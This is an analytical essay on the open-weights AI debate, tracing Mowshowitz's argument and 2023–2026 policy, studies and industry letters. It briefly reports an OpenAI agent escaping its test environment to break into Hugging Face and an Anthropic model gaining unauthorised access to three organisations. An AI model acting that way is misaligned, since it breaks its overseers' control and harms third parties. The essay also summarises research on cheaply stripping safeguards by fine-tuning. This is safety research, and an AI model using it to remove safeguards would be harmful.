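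Surman and his co-author were more concerned with power. They wrote that a handful of people in a few places decide who benefits from AI and who may use it at all. Big companies had also begun to absorb the newcomers, with Google and Amazon investing in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. As a remedy, the two writers proposed stronger competition law as well as open source.

This argument is stronger if one shares Mowshowitz's view of the technology. If advanced AI could give its owners decisive power, entrusting it to three or four chief executives is worrying. Safety tests don't address that concern, because a model can pass every test for weapons and deception and still do what a power-hungry owner wants.

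Mowshowitz answered that spreading the power around would be worse. If enough different actors got unrestricted cutting-edge models, he had "zero idea how that could end non-badly", even if none of them was especially wicked. He also had doubts about the competition law that Mozilla wanted, and called the prospect of antitrust enforcement in AI "rather horrifying" because such rules can forbid rival companies to agree to slow down for safety. A government could reduce this real drawback by exempting safety agreements, though it would have to stop companies from using the exemption to fix prices or keep out rivals.

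Open weights may also do little for competition. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* warns that, without more openness elsewhere, they may create only "the perception of more competition". The market could seem to have many more players while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. NTIA points out that a few companies came to dominate technology during an era that embraced open source software. Surman and his co-author partly conceded this when they wrote that companies can twist open source to consolidate power.

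### The letters of 2026

For more than a year after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the US government was uninterested in checking models before release. That later changed, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials considering a formal review of new models, much like the oversight Trump had scrapped. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng wrote that a new executive order promoted AI while taking security into account, but he repeated the complaint that lobbyists had spent years seeking regulatory capture and trying to suppress open source.

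Open models, many of the most popular of which were Chinese, again faced possible restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some administration officials had sought to limit their use, and that the previous year the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' software. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reported that more than two dozen companies had backed it, including Meta, Mistral and Mozilla. By early August the number was 235, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

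Much of the letter would have fitted into the texts of 2023. It argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders cannot see them fail, and that a broad community can find vulnerabilities in open models and develop safeguards. It also says that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure". SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* adds that the letter expects open weights to create competition in chips, applications and services too. Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had made a research-based case for scrutiny that same month in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wrote that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be able to study it, and that restricting frontier AI to a few companies keeps them out.

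Events that summer had given the first of these arguments some support. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Closed weights do not guarantee safety, but these incidents don't show that the same models would have been safer in public hands, where nobody could have shut down every copy.

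The letter's defence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, was new. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft and Nvidia Lead Push Against US Open-Source AI Restrictions*, the signatories call it a widely used technique and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. The list of supporters had also changed. Andreessen Horowitz was on it again, but this time the organiser was Microsoft, whose president had supported licensing in 2023. TechRadar noted that OpenAI, which LeCun had accused of lobbying against open source, added its name later. This support fits ordinary business interest better than the idea that the big closed laboratories form a single bloc against open models. Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can earn money whichever model a customer runs.

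Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published *Our position on open-weights models*, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to Willison's summary, Amodei worried about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States and people misusing models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic's stated position is therefore narrower than Mowshowitz's in 2023, when he was willing to see a ban above some level of capability. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, and cheap copies of them cost it money, so its commercial interest and its security argument both favour a crackdown on distillation.

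The day after Anthropic's reply, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Their request is closest to the third option in Mowshowitz's reply, which hardly anyone inside the industry was asking for in 2023, although the letter was not about open weights.

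Mozilla has kept its position but changed some of its reasons. In 2024 it and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted a letter that the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* describes as a plea for great caution in regulating open models. Raffi Krikorian, who signed the 2023 statement and is now Mozilla's chief technology officer, gave a more practical argument in Artifacts' *Open it up*. Krikorian accepts that open models are dual-use but thinks a ban wouldn't stop bad actors and would leave much of the internet with no experience of the technology until a breach happened. Mozilla would rather build open guardrails and detection tools, and one of its subsidiaries makes software that combines filters from several suppliers. Such filters protect businesses that install them but don't stop an attacker from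 downloading the weights and running the model without filters.

Krikorian has also applied the argument about concentrated power to open models. Many of the best ones now come from China, and Krikorian considers this as much a concentration risk as the closed providers all being American.

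## Mowshowitz's case against releasing weights, and how it has held up

Mowshowitz built up his case against releasing weights over several weekly posts in October and November 2023, under the recurring heading "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.
2. Nobody can recall the weights once they are out.
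3. A capable enough model lets people do serious harm who used to lack the expertise.
4. Developers should therefore keep sufficiently advanced models closed.

He was fairly relaxed about weak models. When Mistral released one that autumn with hardly any safeguards, he gave it "minus ten million" for open-sourcing, but "ten out of ten for style" because the company hadn't pretended the model was safe. But he expected "GPT-5-level systems" to pose a serious biological threat if anyone released them openly.

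He also did not object to open source software in general. He wrote that nobody wants to run an insecure operating system, and that somebody who sets up a Linux server badly mostly hurts themselves. With AI, plenty of people want the unsafe version, and the harm falls on others.

### Why removal is cheap

In early October Mowshowitz proposed as a general law that anyone who releases an open model is also releasing, within two days, a version that obeys only its user. The two-day figure came from experience, since "uncensored" copies of the smallest Llama 2 model had appeared that quickly, according to Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Meta had also published the base model, which had no safety training to remove.

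Mowshowitz wrote that "harmful knowledge" and "helpful knowledge" are not natural categories, so a model won't treat them differently unless its developers do something very specific to make it. On this view, safety training separates the two artificially, and an attacker only has to undo that separation. Research at Stanford fits this account. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, researchers overrode many of a model's safeguards with ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20. The model then complied with kinds of request that the examples hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had only uncovered behaviour that was already there.

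The twenty cents, however, paid for fine-tuning a closed model through OpenAI's own service. Stanford HAI reported elsewhere that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 lost their safeguards at similar cost, so letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk closer to that of an open one. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found the same weakness in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune.

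The main difference is that a company that keeps its model's weights private can still screen its customers' training data, cut off an abuser or end the service after release. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model responsible for the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, according to a reporter's notes that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

### The altered Llama 2

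Mowshowitz's main evidence on 2 November was the study by Gopal and colleagues, who ran a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, to play openly malicious characters and find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with Meta's safeguards and one that other developers had fine-tuned to answer anything.

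Gopal and colleagues used openly malicious requests because Llama 2's safeguards were imperfect, and a disguised request could get past them. By using only requests that even a weak safeguard would catch, they hoped to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, and then to see how much of those safeguards remained after someone altered the weights.

The ordinary model almost always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried. Nobody got everything they needed in the one to three hours they had, though one participant came very close. All but one of the participants found the altered model much more helpful, but it also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of their time.

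The altered model cost about $200 to create. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power to train the original would cost $3 million to $6 million. They concluded that no safeguard, however good, would survive the release of weights, and proposed making developers liable for very large harms that result from a release.

Mowshowitz overstated the study's findings when he wrote that the altered model would "happily walk you through" making the virus. The researchers thought the model could supply the missing pieces to a user who could recognise its mistakes, but recognising them takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. The study is good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but much weaker evidence that Llama 2 made anyone more dangerous.

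### Was the information already public?

Mowshowitz quoted a joke from someone who thought the study had the wrong target: the researchers had fed a model papers on dangerous viruses, found that it had learned their contents, and concluded that we should ban the model. He answered that he'd gladly ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, as well, but that the papers already exist. (In 2026 he welcomed an American ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.) He conceded that Llama 2 had produced nothing an expert couldn't work out, but argued that it let more people do so. He pointed to cults and terrorist groups that had sought biological weapons and failed for lack of skill.

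Testing that claim requires comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine, and Gopal and colleagues had no search-only group. In *Public Weights?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman guessed that a group without a model would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17 per cent.

A week later Mowshowitz discussed a long report, which he called "highly partisan", attacking the evidence on bioweapons. His description fits *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author argues that to take the danger seriously, a model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lack of information must be an obstacle to making a weapon. If the main difficulty is materials or laboratory work, a better explanation helps little.

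The author then followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper that many people in the field had praised. Some led to statements by Anthropic based on more than 150 hours of expert testing that outsiders could not inspect. Others led to an earlier experiment in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics, again with no comparison group. The author also objected that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded much of this work, and suspected that it was paying for footnotes to support a conclusion it had already reached.

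The essay was mostly right about the evidence. In late 2023, nobody had published an experiment showing that open models increased the danger, an increase that people in this debate call marginal risk. But the essay unfairly described the paper by Seger and colleagues as an argument for a ban. As commenters pointed out, the paper expressly doesn't claim that existing models are too risky, and it asks developers to assess each model and hold back those whose risks outweigh the benefits.

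Advocates of open models say that AI will transform science and that anyone without access to it will be left behind. Mowshowitz replied that they can't then consistently claim it gives no real help to somebody with bad intentions. A commenter on the essay used its author's own example to make the same point, arguing that a model that helps substantially to cure cancer will probably help with bioterrorism too. This is persuasive about future models, but it doesn't establish how capable a model has to be before it gives such help, or whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

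### A trial to settle it

Mowshowitz sketched an experiment that might show whether an unrestricted model would help people make bioweapons. Researchers would randomly assign teams to two groups with the same budget and time. One group would get an unrestricted version of Claude and an Anthropic engineer to help them use it, and the other would get only a similar engineer. Nobody would allow a contest to make bioweapons, so the teams would try to make a harmless compound that takes comparable skill. He wanted sceptics to commit, before the experiment was run, to changing their position if the results went against them.

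He also noted that finding a model dangerous would be more informative than finding it harmless. If a model is dangerous today, later ones will be at least as dangerous, but a harmless result is little evidence about its successors, or about what somebody could do with the same model and a better method. He admitted that this would frustrate his opponents, and it does make his position hard to refute.

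By 2025 developers were testing their models for biological risk and working with outside laboratories (Peppin et al., 2025). That summer the research group Active Site ran a trial a little like the one Mowshowitz had wanted. It randomly assigned about 150 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, although those with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps.

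This counts against a claim Mowshowitz found plausible in 2023, that Anthropic already had versions of Claude that would be dangerous without restrictions. If models two years newer gave novices no clear advantage, the older ones probably gave them less. It is weaker evidence about trained people, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. Anthropic has become more cautious. In May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices with such weapons.

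Other kinds of AI besides chatbots also matter here. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that anyone can get specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but a user has to know what to put in and how to read the result. An AI agent that can run such tools for a beginner would lower that barrier, and a trial of novices asking a chatbot for advice wouldn't detect that effect.

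Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) gives a different reason for calm. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. At the first stage, a poisoned letter might kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that this small warning might never come. Mowshowitz's point about recall adds to the problem, because a ban passed after the first attack would stop the next release but leave people with the copies they already had.

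Open models have now passed the level of GPT-5, and in 2026 Astral Codex Ten still treated the first death from an AI-assisted attack of this kind as a future event. So far, the danger Mowshowitz expected at that level has not led to actual attacks. That is somewhat reassuring, but such attacks were always likely to be rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence.

### Can anything fix it?

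"Nothing Can Fix This" was the boldest part of the heading. Several groups have tried to find a fix. Stanford researchers worked on "self-destructing" models, designed to be hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Others trained safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, but when independent researchers tested some of these, small changes to the attack often broke them.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025) measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards fail. The score is the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model that gets 70 per cent of the questions right but answers only 5 per cent of the requests scores 3.5 per cent. If an attacker gets it to answer 95 per cent of the requests, the score rises to about 67 per cent, although the model has learned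 nothing new. The researchers removed the safeguards from Llama models with just 51 examples, and they describe the gap between the two scores as growing. That makes sense, because good safeguards keep the score near zero, while the score without them rises as models gain hazardous knowledge.

A more promising idea is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with text about biological threats. The resulting models resisted a great deal of later fine-tuning on that subject and lost little of their general ability. Mowshowitz had predicted in 2023 that an open model would soon regain any knowledge its makers had kept from it. For these fairly small models, that proved harder than he expected. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also suits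 a narrow body of facts better than a general skill. For example, a developer can't easily remove the ability to attack software from a model meant to be good at programming.

Developers have also begun to follow the rule Mowshowitz proposed on 9 November 2023, that testing an open model means testing every modification that isn't too expensive. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk, and OpenAI published the weights. If one accepts the rule, the release was defensible. Its weak points are that OpenAI set its own threshold and that outsiders have unlimited time to find a better attack.

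Mowshowitz was right about safeguards added by fine-tuning but too sweeping about everything else. A developer can make an open model safer by leaving things out of it, or by releasing only models that are harmless even in the wrong hands. Neither method helps when the danger is the model's general ability. A 2025 paper listed on FAR.AI's *All Publications* page identifies 16 open technical challenges in managing the risks of open-weight models, from training data to monitoring after release.

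### Research without the weights

Mowshowitz took safety research more seriously than any other benefit of open models. In October 2023 the researcher Andrew Critch listed several good studies of how language models work internally, all of which relied on open models including Llama 2, and asked people worried about AI to admit that LeCun had a point. Mowshowitz agreed that open weights had sped up this work, but asked how much of it had needed Llama 2, when researchers could have used a weaker model or got a laboratory to cooperate.

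He preferred structured access, in which chosen researchers study a closed model in depth without receiving its weights. He thought this could keep most of the security of a closed model while giving researchers more insight and more stable results, since companies often change their models without notice. He also wanted someone to work out exactly what kinds of access each type of research requires. Keeping the weights in one place matters because even a restricted release can leak. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, and its weights leaked online within about a week.

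Seger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They think open source has so far done much more good than harm, and they weigh three benefits: outside evaluation, faster progress and less concentrated control. Openness helps defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, but Seger and colleagues expect the reverse for highly capable models, because attackers can study the model for weaknesses while defenders need a lot of time and money to find and repair them. They recommend structured access and staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, but admit that these also have shortcomings.

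The paper's conclusion, unlike Mowshowitz's heading, allows that a model too risky to release today may become safe to release once society is better prepared. Mowshowitz complained that the paper covered only misuse and ignored loss of control. That was nearly true, although the paper briefly mentions models that might acquire money or copy their own weights.

Structured access lets the developer decide who studies its model. A researcher whose findings embarrass the developer may lose that access, but no one can take back weights the researcher has already downloaded. Structured access could replace open weights only if someone other than the developer decided who gets access.

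### How far behind open models are

Mowshowitz wrote on 9 November 2023 that "the strongest models are not going to be open source any time soon." Three years later he is still right, as the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all closed. But the best open models are only some months behind, so keeping the leading ones closed now mostly delays the spread of their abilities rather than preventing it. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix security holes or improve the screening of dangerous orders.

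Chinese developers' lead in open models changes the politics of Mowshowitz's argument. In July 2026, he thought a White House worried about models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could offer a better American open model, stop people from using the Chinese ones, or do both. He feared that public money for American open models would make the safety situation worse.

An American law against releasing weights would no longer keep powerful models off the internet by itself. When Mowshowitz considered enforcement in October 2023, he answered mainly that companies could protect their weights from theft, but that wouldn't stop a foreign developer from releasing its own. Putting his conclusion into practice would now require China's agreement, or at least its self-restraint. His premises about safeguards and recall don't depend on where a model comes from.

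### His view in 2026

The heading in his July 2026 post was "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The new wording is more accurate, since it names weights and limits the claim to the most advanced models, but his view has hardly changed. He still thinks arguments that rely on many people checking the code apply to real open source software and mostly not to weights. He dismissed that month's industry letter supporting open models as a list of platitudes.

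He has also become more impatient with the demand that new laws leave open models alone. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful AI systems, he wrote "Pick at most one, sir," arguing that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

In practice he is more willing to compromise than this suggests. He supported the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, even though it exempts open models, which can't have such a switch. He called the exemption unprincipled but thought the rest of the bill was obviously worth having.
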